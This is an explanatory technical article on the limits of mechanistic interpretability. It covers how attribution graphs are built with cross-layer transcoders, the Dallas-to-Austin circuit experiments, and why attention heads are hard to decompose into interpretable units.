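# Limits of mechanistic interpretability: attention, coverage of prompts and errors in labelling features

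## What does a circuit researcher take apart, and how is an attribution graph built?

Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain a neural network's output by the steps of the computation inside it. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) compared this to turning a compiled program back into source code a person can read. A circuit is a set of internal parts that together produce some behaviour. The best-known tool for finding circuits on a single prompt is the attribution graph, a diagram of the parts that were active while the model computed its next word, with arrows showing how each part affected the others and the output.

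Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic set out the method in its present form in *Circuit Tracing* (2025). In the companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They estimated that the graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Much of the other published evidence comes from small open models such as Google's Gemma-2 2B. All these models are old or small by the standards of late 2026, so results on them may not hold for newer ones.

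Where the method falls short follows closely from how researchers build a graph, and that in turn depends on how a language model works.

### Tokens, layers and heads

To introduce the method, Lindsey and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Haiku continue the text "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The model answered "Austin". A person would need to know that Dallas is in Texas and that the capital of Texas is Austin. The output alone does not show whether the model went through the same two steps or had memorised a similar sentence from its training data.

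A transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words, fragments of words or special characters. It turns each token into a vector called an embedding. At each token position, the model then keeps a running vector called the residual stream, which starts as the embedding. Each layer reads from this vector through a linear projection and adds its output to it, so the vector at any depth is the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. The vector has hundreds of dimensions in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into logits, one number for each token in its vocabulary, which determine each token's probability of coming next.

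The layers alternate between two types. An MLP ("multi-layer perceptron") layer processes each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each resulting number (the neurons), multiplies by a second matrix and adds the result to the stream. Because it never combines positions, an MLP layer cannot by itself move information about "Dallas" to the final word "is", where the model has to produce its answer.

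Attention layers move information between token positions. Each layer contains several attention heads, which run in parallel and independently add their outputs to the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues showed that a head's computation separates into a part that determines where information comes from and a part that determines what information the head moves.

The QK circuit decides where. Write x(i) for the residual stream at position i. The head multiplies it by a query matrix Q to get a query, multiplies the vector at each position j up to and including i by a key matrix K to get a key, and takes the dot product of the two. This is the attention score:

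score(i, j) = Q x(i) · K x(j)

A softmax then turns the scores into the attention pattern, a set of positive weights that add up to 1:

pattern(i, j) = exp(score(i, j)) / Σ exp(score(i, k)), summed over all positions k up to i

If an attention head's scores for three positions are 2, 0 and 0, its weights are about 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11. Raising the first score to 4 increases its weight to about 0.96 and lowers the other two to about 0.02 each, even though their scores have not changed.

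The OV circuit decides what. The head multiplies the vector at each source position by a value matrix V, averages the results with the weights from the pattern, and multiplies by an output matrix O:

output(i) = O V Σ pattern(i, j) x(j), summed over j

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) gives simple examples of what OV circuits do. In a copying head, the OV circuit turns "this token is X" into "say X next". In a previous-token head, it turns "this token is X" into "the token before this one was X". Each head works through a small space, often of 64 or 128 dimensions, so it can read and write only a small part of the residual stream. Its QK and OV circuits therefore have low rank, meaning that they use few independent directions.

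The OV and QK circuits differ in linearity, which matters a great deal for attribution graphs. Once the attention pattern is given, the OV circuit is linear, so doubling the input doubles the output, and the effect of a sum is the sum of the effects. The QK circuit is nonlinear because it multiplies one residual stream vector by another and then applies a softmax. To get around this, Elhage and colleagues proposed running the model twice, recording every head's attention pattern on the first run and inserting the recorded patterns on the second. They called this freezing the attention patterns. In a model that has only attention layers, it makes the logits of the second run a linear function of the input tokens.

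### From neurons to features

MLP layers are also nonlinear, and most of their neurons are polysemantic, meaning that each responds to many unrelated things. This makes individual neurons difficult to use as units of study. The leading explanation is superposition, the storage of more concepts than there are neurons or dimensions. *Toy Models of Superposition* demonstrated it in very small networks trained on artificial data. One network had to represent five features in two dimensions. When all the features were active most of the time, it kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was active only rarely, it stored more of them along overlapping directions. Overlapping features can interfere with each other, but this rarely happens if they are seldom active together.

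If this is what happens in language models, the units worth studying are directions rather than neurons. The standard way to look for them is to train a second, wider network, constrained so that only a few of its units are active at once. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) give the general form in *circuit-tracer*, an open-source library for building attribution graphs. An encoder maps a vector from the model to a much longer list of numbers, often 32 times as long or more, nearly all of which are zero. A decoder then produces a vector from the nonzero ones. Each entry in the list is a feature. Many features are active on text that has something recognisable in common, such as a particular word, language or topic.

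A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is trained to reconstruct its input, so it breaks a model's state at one point into features but doesn't show how the model got from one state to the next. A transcoder is trained to predict an MLP layer's output from that layer's input. Its features therefore stand in for the layer's computation, and researchers can trace the effect of one feature on another without going through the MLP's nonlinear neurons.

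Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), in which a feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can write to the output of that layer's MLP and of every later one. Let x(ℓ) be the residual stream at layer ℓ and y(ℓ) the true output of the MLP there. The encoder computes the feature activations a(ℓ):

a(ℓ) = JumpReLU( E(ℓ) x(ℓ) )

E(ℓ) is the encoder matrix, with one row per feature, and JumpReLU sets any value below a threshold to zero and leaves larger values as they are. The decoder's estimate of the MLP output, ŷ(ℓ), adds up contributions from the features of this layer and all earlier ones:

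ŷ(ℓ) = D(1→ℓ) a(1) + D(2→ℓ) a(2) + … + D(ℓ→ℓ) a(ℓ)

Here D(k→ℓ) is the decoder matrix through which features that read at layer k write to layer ℓ. Training minimises the sum of two losses. The reconstruction loss is the squared distance between the estimate and the truth, over all layers:

L(reconstruction) = Σ ‖ŷ(ℓ) − y(ℓ)‖², summed over layers ℓ

The sparsity loss charges for every active feature:

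L(sparsity) = λ Σ tanh( c · ‖d(i)‖ · a(i) ), summed over all features i in all layers

Here d(i) contains all of feature i's decoder weights, so the penalty depends on how much the feature writes, and λ and c are constants that the researchers choose. The function tanh rises from 0 and levels off at 1, so a strongly active feature is penalized hardly more than a moderately active one, and the total is close to a count of active features. The two losses conflict because more active features would improve the reconstruction but make the result harder to read.

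Anthropic trained CLTs with up to 30 million features for Claude 3.5 Haiku and up to 10 million for an 18-layer research model called 18L. The largest CLT for Haiku averaged about 235 active features per token, and the largest for 18L averaged 88.

Features are allowed to write to multiple layers because models tend to repeat the same information across layers. In many models the norm of the residual stream grows from layer to layer, so a piece of information fades in relative terms unless later layers keep amplifying it. With a separate transcoder for each layer, the same concept appears as a chain of near-duplicate features. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the per-layer graph had a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen features, which the CLT collapsed into features at layer 1. In one comparison by Ameisen and colleagues, the average path from input to output was 3.7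 steps long with per-layer transcoders and 2.3 with a CLT. The shorter graph is easier to read but departs from the model's own sequence of steps. The per-layer graph showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing one another over several layers, but the CLT graph did not.

CLTs also take a lot of computing power to train. In a model with L layers, a CLT has roughly L/2 times as many decoder weights as per-layer transcoders with the same number of features. For some time, outside researchers had few ways to train CLTs at scale. In *CLT-Forge*, Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) released an open library for this and trained a CLT with 65,536 features in each of the 16 layers of Llama-3.2-1B, a small open model from Meta. The run took 17 hours on a single machine with eight H100 processors.

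### From the model to a graph

Researchers first use a trained CLT to build a replacement model, which is the original model with the CLT's estimates in place of its MLP outputs. The attention layers are unchanged. On a varied set of text snippets, the best replacement model for 18L agreed with the original about the most likely next token half the time. The set was harder than ordinary text because it contained only tokens that 18L predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence. Even so, a replacement model that disagrees with the original half the time is a weak basis for explaining it, and small errors in early layers build up in later ones.

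Ameisen and colleagues therefore correct the replacement model for each prompt so that it matches the original model. They run the original model on the prompt, measure the difference between the true MLP output and the CLT's estimate at every layer and token position, and add that difference back as a constant. In the graph, each difference becomes an error node, which affects other nodes but has no inputs and can't be interpreted.

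They also freeze the attention pattern of every head at its values from the original run, as in the thought experiment of Elhage and colleagues. They do the same for normalisation. Before each layer, the model divides the residual stream by a measure of its length, and this division is nonlinear unless the divisor is fixed.

The result is called a local replacement model because its error terms and attention patterns are specific to one prompt. Its output on that prompt is identical to the original model's, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds because the error terms make up for whatever the features get wrong. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function at one point and drifts away from it elsewhere. They use the term "mechanistic faithfulness" for the separate question of whether the replacement reaches its output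 by the same steps as the original.

What the freezing does achieve is that all direct effects between features are now linear, so that researchers can measure each one separately and add them up. The graph has four types of node: the embeddings of the prompt's tokens, the active features at each position, the error nodes, and the logits of the most likely next tokens. The library by Hanna and colleagues takes up to ten such tokens, or fewer if fewer already account for 95% of the probability. The edge from a source feature s to a target t is the source's activation times a weight:

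edge(s→t) = a(s) · w(s→t)

To find w(s→t), a researcher carries the vectors that s writes to the layers before t along every available route to the place where t reads, adds up the results, and measures how well the sum lines up with t's encoder vector. A vector travels along the residual stream unchanged. Where a route passes through an attention head, the head's OV matrix transforms the vector and the frozen attention weight scales it. Routes through other features do not count here, since they appear in the graph as chains of several edges.

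Suppose a Dallas feature has activation 6 and a weight of 0.5 onto a Texas feature, so the edge between them is 6 × 0.5 = 3. If a feature for the word "state" contributes another 1 and an error node contributes −0.5, the Texas feature's total input is 3.5, and the feature is active if that exceeds its threshold. Incoming edges in a real graph add up the same way, so the graph fully breaks down each feature's input by source, including the error nodes.

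Linearity also reduces the computation needed to build the graph. Earlier researchers switched features off one at a time, rerunning the model each time, or used rough estimates based on gradients. Hanna and colleagues explain that with the nonlinearities frozen, one backward pass from a target node gives the exact direct effect of every earlier node on it.

The full graph is still far too large to read, with up to millions of edges even for a short prompt. Pruning brings it down. The algorithm of Ameisen and colleagues replaces every edge by its absolute value and rescales the edges into each node so that they add up to 1. Writing A for the resulting table of edges, it then adds up the strength of all paths of every length:

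B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

B gives each node's total influence on the output, direct and indirect. By default, the algorithm keeps the nodes that account for about 80% of that influence, and then the edges that account for about 98% of what remains. This cuts the number of nodes roughly tenfold and the number of edges roughly 500-fold. The paper describes these thresholds as arbitrary, but they affect the size of the graph. The graph for one prompt about an acronym had 236 nodes at a threshold of 0.95, 55 at the default of 0.8 and 27 at 0.7. On other prompts, hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges can remain.

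### Labels, groups and the road to Austin

A computer can do everything up to this point, but the nodes are only numbered features, and someone has to work out what they stand for. Researchers look at the passages of text on which a feature is most active, the output tokens it promotes most strongly, and its neighbours in the graph, then give it a short label. Features in early layers are often easy to label because many are active on one particular word. Late features that promote one particular output are often easy too. Features in the middle layers are more abstract and harder to label. Ameisen and colleagues sometimes started from labels written by a language model, but generally found human labels more reliable.

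Labelling features takes a lot of judgement. One feature in the graph for the Dallas prompt is active on text about landmarks in central Texas, which would suggest a label to do with tourism or geography. Lindsey and colleagues instead labelled it a "say Austin" feature, because it promotes the token "Austin" more than any other and they decided that its output was what mattered on this prompt.

They then merged features that seemed to play the same role into supernodes. The "capital" supernode combined four features active on the exact word "capital" with several broader ones, including one active on words for a capital city in Turkish, Hindi, Indonesian and German. The "Texas" supernode combined several features that concerned aspects of Texas but weren't specific to Dallas or Austin. The "say a capital" supernode combined features that promote the names of capitals in general.

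After this grouping, the graph is readable. The Dallas features, with some help from features for "state", activate the Texas features. Separately, the "capital" features activate the "say a capital" features. The Texas and "say a capital" features then jointly raise the logit for "Austin", partly directly and partly through the "say Austin" features. A direct edge also runs from Dallas to "say Austin", bypassing Texas. Lindsey and colleagues concluded that the model reasons in two steps on this prompt but also uses a shortcut, so neither of the two simple hypotheses was quite right.

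Merging features by hand is slow, and Ameisen and colleagues found no automatic method that could produce all the groupings they needed. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extended circuit tracing to a Gemma model that takes images as well as text, but still relied on human experts to derive the final circuit from each graph. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) describes a pipeline in which language models write the labels and form the supernodes, with useful results on 15 reference graphs. Those graphs all came from a single model, though, and the pipeline groups features without using their layer, their position in the prompt or their connections to other features, which a human researcher would normally consider.

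### Changing Texas to California

A finished graph describes the local replacement model and is only a hypothesis about the original. Researchers test it by changing the activation of some features in the original model and observing what follows. Lindsey and colleagues fixed their feature labels and groups before measuring any of these effects, and the results fit the graph. When they set the Dallas features to a negative multiple of their normal activation, the Texas features weakened, "say a capital" hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing "capital" weakened "say a capital" and left the Texas features largely unchanged. Suppressing "say a capital" made the model continue with something other than a capital.

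The most telling experiment replaced the middle step. The same analysis of a prompt about "the state containing Oakland" had given the researchers a set of California features. They went back to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones. Before the change the model gave "Austin" a probability of 98%, and afterwards it gave "Sacramento" 97%. They repeated the swap with features from other prompts, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* gives these results:

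| Features put in place of Texas | Strength | Most likely output |
|---|---|---|
| California | 2× | Sacramento (97%) |
| Georgia | 2× | Atlanta (78%) |
| British Columbia | 8× | Victoria (92%) |
| China | 8× | Beijing (66%) |
| Byzantine Empire | 8× | Constantinople (93%) |

The prompt contained the word "Dallas" every time, so a memorised link from Dallas to Austin cannot fully explain the model's answers. Some part of the model supplies the capital of whatever place these features represent. Features for places that are not US states needed four times the strength, so Lindsey and colleagues suggested that they fit less naturally into the circuit for this prompt.

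Hanna and colleagues repeated the experiment on Gemma-2 2B, using a CLT with 2.5 million features, and again found Texas features between Dallas and Austin. They multiplied the activations of the Texas features by −4 and those of the California features by 10, in layers 16 to 21. The most likely output changed from "Austin", at 44%, to "Sacramento", at 30%, with "Austin" still at 9%. The effect was weaker than in Claude 3.5 Haiku and took larger changes, but Gemma-2 2B, a much smaller model from a different developer, has the same intermediate step.

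The method works well on the Dallas example, but even here it can fail at three steps. First, it freezes attention. The Gemma graph has Texas features at the position of "Dallas" and the answer at the position of "is", so some attention head must carry the information across. The graph records this transfer but not why the head gave weight to "Dallas" rather than to another word. Draye and colleagues still list this among the open problems of their library in 2026. Second, the CLT's reconstruction is incomplete. Whatever the CLT misses enters the graph through error nodes, and a researcher who traces the answer back to an error node can go no further. Third, people label the features. They decided that a handful of features, each active on a different Texas-related subject, together meant "Texas". A wrong name would not have changed any node, edge or number in the graph.

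## Why is an attention layer harder to decompose than an MLP layer?

A transcoder divides an MLP layer into features that researchers can label and connect in a graph. Nobody has an equally good tool for attention layers, so researchers who build an attribution graph take the attention patterns as given. Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) write in *HeadVis* that such a tool would have to produce a set of attention units, which they call "attentional features", that each have a single behaviour and together reproduce what the layer does. Anthropic released HeadVis, a program for inspecting attention heads, in May 2026. The heads that Luger and colleagues examined with it in Claude 3.5 Haiku help explain why attention units are hard to find, but part of the difficulty comes from the arithmetic of the two kinds of layer.

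### What a neuron computes and what a head computes

An MLP neuron adds f(u · x) times w to the residual stream x at its own token position, where u is its input vector, w its output vector and f a nonlinear function. It is rank-1 because it reads from one direction and writes to one. A transcoder feature has the same form, with a row of the encoder as u and a column of the decoder as w, so describing it requires knowing what text activates it and what its output vector does. Luger and colleagues believe that transcoder features can be mechanistically faithful because the transcoder has the same architecture as the layer it replaces, but they call this an assumption and note that it sometimes fails.

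An attention head compares two positions. Its score can be rewritten with a single matrix W, the product of the transposed query matrix and the key matrix:

score(i, j) = x(i)ᵀ W x(j)

This is a bilinear form, meaning it is linear in each of the two vectors when the other is fixed. W has a row and a column for every dimension of the residual stream, but its rank can't exceed the head dimension. Describing the head requires specifying which content at the query position combines with which content at the key position, and there may be many such combinations.

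Suppose 200 features are active at each position in a prompt. The input to a transcoder feature at one position is then a sum of 200 contributions. An attention head's score for two positions is a sum over pairs of features, one from each position, so it has 200 × 200 = 40,000 contributions. A 20-token prompt has 210 pairs of positions, counting each token with itself and with every earlier token, so one head has 8.4 million contributions. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, which brings the total to about 1.2 billion.

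Most of these contributions are presumably tiny, but researchers still have to find the larger ones. In *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) tried to describe heads in GPT-2 small by rules about pairs of features. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of features in the dictionary, so they could not check every pair. For each output they wanted to explain, they selected 100 promising key features, then 100 query features for each key feature, and searched only those 10,000 pairs.

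The distance between tokens also makes an attention layer harder to decompose. Many models use rotary position embedding, which rotates the query by an angle that depends on this distance. O'Desky (2026), in *On attention heads and bilinear forms*, points out that an attention head in such a model has a different bilinear form at every distance. Two features that interact strongly when their tokens are adjacent may interact differently when the tokens are 50 positions apart.

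### How many directions does a head use?

*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of why one direction each for the query and the key is often too few. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Mary Sue. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt Mary" with "Sue". In the heads responsible, a "Mary" feature at the query interacts with a "token after Mary" feature at the key. Separately, features for the name of an aunt or uncle interact with each other. Mixed pairs, such as "Mary" at the query with "name of an aunt or uncle" at the key, contribute little.

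A rank-1 form can't do this, because each pair's contribution is the product of one number for the query feature and one for the key feature. If both matching pairs contribute, all four numbers must be nonzero, so the mixed pairs contribute too. The heads in this example therefore need a rank of at least 2. Kamath and colleagues found several further interactions in them.

A head can have high rank even if it follows a single, simple rule. An induction head, for example, continues repeated text. If "A B" occurred earlier and the current token is "A", the head attends to "B" and copies it. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* describes the QK circuit of such a head as a match between "this token is X" at the query and "the token before this one was X" at the key, for every X. Matching each of n tokens only to itself takes rank n. A vocabulary contains tens of thousands of tokens, far more than a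 head has dimensions, so many tokens have to share directions.

O'Desky measured the rank of 9,512 heads in 14 open models, including GPT-2 and the 24-billion-parameter Mistral Small. An exact count of directions is of little use here because a direction that hardly matters counts as much as a dominant one. O'Desky instead used the participation ratio, which weighs the directions by their singular values σ, the strengths with which the matrix uses them:

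effective rank = (Σ σ²)² / Σ σ⁴

This equals 1 for a rank-1 form and n for a form with n equally strong directions. The median over all heads was 48.5, and fewer than 1% of heads were below 2.

These numbers describe what a head could respond to across all possible text, but it may use far fewer directions on a particular passage. *Compressible Softmax-Attended Language under Incompressible Attention* (Lee, 2026) compared the two in five open models of up to 7 billion parameters. Depending on the model, the typical head needed 38 to 75 directions to account for 90% of the variance in its learned matrix, but only 2 to 11 for 90% of the variance in its scores on a 256-token passage. The few directions that matter change with the passage, so a researcher can't identify them once and ignore the others. Small errors in the scores also become larger errors in the attention pattern. Keeping only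 the ten strongest directions moved roughly 16 to 23% of the attention to different positions.

The number of directions can be lower still for a single pair of tokens. Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026), in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, studied heads in GPT-2 and the small open model Pythia-160M that help identify which of two people in a sentence receives an object. In most of these heads, a handful of directions (typically one to four in Pythia) accounted for the attention on a given pair. The measure counts only the smallest set of directions whose contributions reach the full amount, so it leaves out any that contribute negatively. The directions that contributed most often had some of the smallest singular values, so a researcher who simplified the head's matrix by dropping its weakest directions could drop the ones that mattered.

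Interpretability researchers most want to know the rank of a single behaviour, meaning the number of directions it uses. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) measures this for a few behaviours in Llama 3.1-8B, an open model from Meta. The researchers compared queries with keys that matched on a chosen property and with keys that didn't, and counted the directions in which the two cases differed. Heads that pick out the items in a list belonging to a requested category, such as fruits, used one direction per category. In heads that recall which box contains a given object, matching by the order in which the objects appeared took two or three directions, and matching by the object itself took nine or ten. When the researchers swapped the category directions of two tokens, much of the attention moved to the other token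 but some stayed where it was, so the head was also using something else.

A head's weights can have high rank even if each of its behaviours is simple. Some behaviours fit in one direction, and a head with 64 or 128 dimensions has room for many of them. However, the method used on Llama finds only the properties that a researcher thinks to test for.

### Positions compete for attention

A neuron's activation depends only on its own input, whereas softmax makes each attention weight depend on the scores of all positions.

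Suppose a head gives a score of 6 to any token of type A, 3 to any token of type B, and 0 to everything else. In a passage with one B and eleven ordinary tokens, B gets an attention weight of 0.65. If an A replaces one of the ordinary tokens, A gets 0.93 and B drops to 0.05, although the B token and its score are unchanged. The head follows the rule "attend to A if there is one, and otherwise to B", but no pair of features represents this rule. Someone who examined only the score between the query and B would find the same explanation for it in both passages, and could not tell why B had lost almost all of its attention.

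For small changes the size of the effect follows from the derivative of softmax. If the score of position k rises slightly, the weight on another position j changes at this rate:

∂ pattern(i, j) / ∂ score(i, k) = − pattern(i, j) · pattern(i, k)

For instance, if position j has an attention weight of 0.5 and position k has 0.3, raising k's attention score by 0.1 lowers j's weight by about 0.015. This effect is strongest between positions that both have large weights.

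Softmax also makes it harder to split a head into simpler ones. The score itself is easy to split, since any form of rank 64 is exactly a sum of 64 rank-1 forms. But 64 rank-1 heads would each apply a softmax to their own scores, and adding the results is not the same as applying one softmax to the total. Take the "Aunt Mary Sue" prompt with invented scores. One part of the head gives 2 points to the name of an aunt or uncle, and another gives 2 points to a token that follows "Mary":

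| | "Mary" | "Sue" | "loved" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score for being an aunt's name | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Score for following "Mary" | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Attention with one softmax over the total | 0.12 | 0.87 | 0.02 |
| Average attention of two separate heads | 0.29 | 0.63 | 0.08 |

The original head concentrates its attention on the token that meets both conditions. The two separate heads spread their attention more widely, and "Mary" gets more than twice as much as it does from the original head.

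In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic tried a related decomposition on a real model. They trained rank-1 query and key features and added up their scores before a single softmax, which avoids the problem in the table, but they found no version that closely matched the original attention patterns while using far fewer active features than the head had dimensions. They suspected that a reasonable number of rank-1 features might not be enough, but could not rule out a fault in their training method. The work was preliminary, and they moved on to features of higher rank.

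Competition between positions seems to matter in practice, at least in GPT-2 small. Friedman and colleagues looked for what they call absence rules. For example, a head might promote "English" when a Canadian city appears before "speaks", unless the city is Montreal. They searched the weights for distractors. A distractor is a key feature that draws more attention from the same query than the usual key feature does, but suppresses the output feature. Even in the first layer, more than a quarter of the features they examined had one. When the distractor was present in real text, the output feature tended to be less active.

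A researcher who looks only at the passages where an output feature is most active will tend to miss such a rule, because the distractor keeps the feature's activation low. The newer tools have a similar limitation. Kamath and colleagues can list what raised or lowered the score at each position, but they have no automatic way to find the competing positions that mattered. Luger and colleagues have so far studied one query and one key at a time, so they would not see a priority rule like this, and they don't know how often heads use such rules.

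### Several jobs in one head

Both neurons and heads can be polysemantic, but the consequences differ. A neuron might be active on both Hebrew text and prices. If its activation is 3, it adds 3w to the residual stream in either case, where w is its output weight vector. Later layers can distinguish Hebrew from prices only if other neurons are active too. A neuron therefore can't usefully serve two unrelated functions without superposition, in which the distinction between them is spread over several neurons.

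An attention head adds a vector that depends on the information at the position it attends to. It may write along one direction when it attends to part of a year and along another when it attends to a line break, and later layers can read either direction without using any other head's output. Luger and colleagues conclude that a head can be polysemantic without superposition. Splitting each head separately is enough to decompose an attention layer if each job belongs to one head, but it won't recover jobs that are spread over several heads.

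The weight matrices in GPT-2 small have high enough rank for one attention head to do several jobs. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) reports that the query, key, value and output matrices of all 144 heads have the full rank of 64. Their effective rank is also fairly close to 64 on average, though it is well below 64 for some heads.

*Attention-based representations for multi-task computation* (2026) considers two particular tasks, each of which a single attention head can easily support if a linear classifier reads its output. It proves that one head can't support both at once unless its value vectors have many dimensions or its numbers are very precise. Heads in the same layer may also interfere with one another. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025) found that the combined output of an attention layer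 occupies fewer dimensions than other activations in the model, and suggests that this is partly because the heads' output spaces overlap. Where they overlap, a vector's direction is a less reliable guide to which head produced it and why.

### Heads on narrow tasks and on ordinary text

Researchers have often named heads after the one task they were studying when they discovered them. Several earlier studies of GPT-2 small, for example, found heads that systematically favoured the wrong answer. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) examined one of them, the seventh head in layer 10, across the whole training distribution. They found that when earlier layers predict a token that has already appeared in the text, the head suppresses that prediction, which keeps the model from copying too readily. This account explained 76.9% of the head's impact. The head had favoured the wrong answer in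 the earlier studies because the token it suppressed on those narrow tasks was the right one.

Kamath and colleagues warn that the head labels in their diagrams describe only the role a head plays on the prompt being studied. Researchers can use HeadVis to check such labels against ordinary text. It shows a head's attention patterns on many passages, and for any pair of tokens it can list the features that contributed most to the attention score and to the output.

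This worked well for one induction head. At the word "gleam", the head attended to the line break after "dream" in an earlier line of a poem. The query feature represented an "ea" sound at the end of a line, and the key feature represented a line break after an "ee" sound. The OV circuit then copied the line break. This head matches sounds where an ordinary induction head matches tokens, but the copying step is identical.

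Anthropic's researchers knew the line-width head, which is in an early layer, from a study of how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides when to start a new line. It attends from one line break to the previous one and helps to compute the width of a line. On ordinary text, Luger and colleagues saw that it also links the pieces of long words, such as "interpret" and "ability", and the two parts of a year, since the tokeniser splits 1776 into "1" and "776".

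They then used principal component analysis to project the head's queries, keys and outputs onto the few directions along which each varied most. The three behaviours formed separate clusters in each set of vectors. Together with the attention patterns, this is good evidence that the head is polysemantic. A stronger test would be to build three heads with one behaviour each and check that they jointly reproduce the original, but nobody had done this when the study appeared.

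Even for the simplest of these behaviours, finding the right features didn't let the researchers fully predict what the head would do. The attention patterns and the feature contributions both suggested that the head handles every year from 1000 to 1999. But when the researchers tried one year after another in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986.

Kamath and colleagues first found the answer-selection head on a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, where it attended to the option that the model had marked as correct. Multiple-choice questions are rare in ordinary text, and none of the passages where the head attended most strongly contained one. In the examples that Luger and colleagues examined, the head seemed to have a more general role of finding whatever the model was about to mention again and copying it. For instance,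 in a dialogue between two people, it used the same template with different features.

Principal component analysis gave one continuous cloud with no clusters, so it didn't show whether this was one behaviour or many. The features involved didn't show this either, because different examples used entirely different sets. The best evidence came from the head's weights. The researchers took the "correct answer" feature and looked for other features that the key matrix maps to nearly the same place. These were also features for relevant content, although they point in almost unrelated directions in the residual stream. The same test on the year behaviour of the line-width head returned only features about years.

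Luger and colleagues therefore lean towards the view that the head has a single behaviour, which may need a high rank because it has to recognise many kinds of relevance. They are not fully convinced, since they looked at a handful of examples and their description of the head is too loose to test on many passages and count the failures.

The **same-set suppression head**, from the middle layers, attends mostly between names of places, people and teams. The researchers had to do some experimenting to see which names attend to which. In an invented sentence, the token "Madrid" attended to Messi, who never played for Real Madrid, rather than to Modrić, who did. The researchers then generated 185 sentences stating that five cities were all in a certain country, when one of the five was foreign. In 98% of them, the country attended more to the foreign city than to any of the country's own cities,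 compared with about 20% expected from a head with no preference.

The head's weights explain the result. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. In the residual stream, a country and its own cities have an average similarity of 0.17. After the head applies its query and key matrices, that average falls to −0.47, while the similarity between a country and foreign cities is 0.01. As a result, a country's own cities get low scores.

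The head's behaviour was much less clear on real text. Some passages with strong attention had nothing to do with places, and others had places from a single region with no odd one out. In one passage about a trip to Zambia, the head attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to the "a" in "we've had a real laugh", with a weight of 0.87. An earlier head had attended from that "a" to the name of a Zambian charity and written Zambian features at the position of "a". The suppression head responded to those features, which the tokens alone do not reveal.

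Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" reduced the weight to 0.08, as the researchers had predicted, and replacing it with Zambia's capital, Lusaka, gave 0.10. With the other 51 African countries, the median was 0.27. This fits the idea that the head avoids matching places, but 0.27 is far below the original 0.87, so the mismatch between the two countries can't fully explain the original attention. Luger and colleagues think the mechanism is real but only part of what the head does with places. The 98% success rate also came from a narrow task of 185 sentences, so it is little guide to how much of the head's behaviour on ordinary text the mechanism explains.

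### How strong is the evidence for each obstacle?

Luger and colleagues name four obstacles to decomposing attention layers. The most basic is that researchers don't know what an attention unit looks like. They expect it to resemble a head, perhaps with a different number of dimensions or a different nonlinearity, so they study heads as a substitute for now. *When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* questions this working assumption, because a head that looks uninterpretable may be doing several jobs, or only part of a job it shares with other heads.

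The evidence for polysemantic heads is the strongest of the four, because the line-width head is a clear example in a real model and Luger and colleagues found it without much searching. But they chose it partly because its behaviours separated so cleanly, so it may be easier to split than most heads. The claim that a head can be polysemantic without superposition is an argument from how heads write their output. Luger and colleagues have not established whether the line-width head is an example.

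The weights of almost every attention head measured so far have a high effective rank, but this doesn't show that individual attention units do. Luger and colleagues think that most units might fit in rank 2 to 6, a range in which researchers have interpreted features before, or that some might need nearly the full dimension of a head. The object-matching behaviour in Llama has rank 9 or 10, which is above that range. The answer-selection head could be a single unit with a much higher rank, but nobody has a complete description of it.

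On the output side, Jermyn and colleagues grouped attention features by the heads that carried them and found that the group sizes ranged smoothly from small to large. They had expected two distinct families of attention units: narrow ones that move a single piece of information, and broad ones, such as induction, that copy almost anything. If the smooth range reflects the units themselves, researchers can't simply choose one rank for the narrow units and another for the broad ones.

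The remaining obstacle is attention superposition, in which attention units are spread over several heads that also serve other units. Luger and colleagues suspect that it occurs, but as of May 2026 they had no confirmed example in a real language model.

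## Is one attention behaviour spread over several heads?

*Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) breaks attention superposition into two conditions: one unit is spread over several heads, and one head contains parts of several units. The line-width head is evidence only for the second condition.

If a behaviour is spread over several heads, and each of those heads also contributes to other behaviours, explaining heads one at a time doesn't work well. As He and colleagues point out, one head's attention pattern then explains only part of the mechanism, and it may mislead because some of the attention belongs to unrelated behaviours.

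### Two heads, more than two rules

The idea began with one-layer transformers trained on skip-trigrams, which are rules of the form "if A appeared earlier and the current token is B, predict C". Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023) describes these models. For example, one head can't implement both "0 … 1, predict 4" and "0 … 2, predict 5" by attending to the 0, because the output of its OV circuit depends only on the attended token and is the same whether the current token is 1 or 2. When there were more such incompatible rules than heads, the trained models spread each rule over at least two heads.

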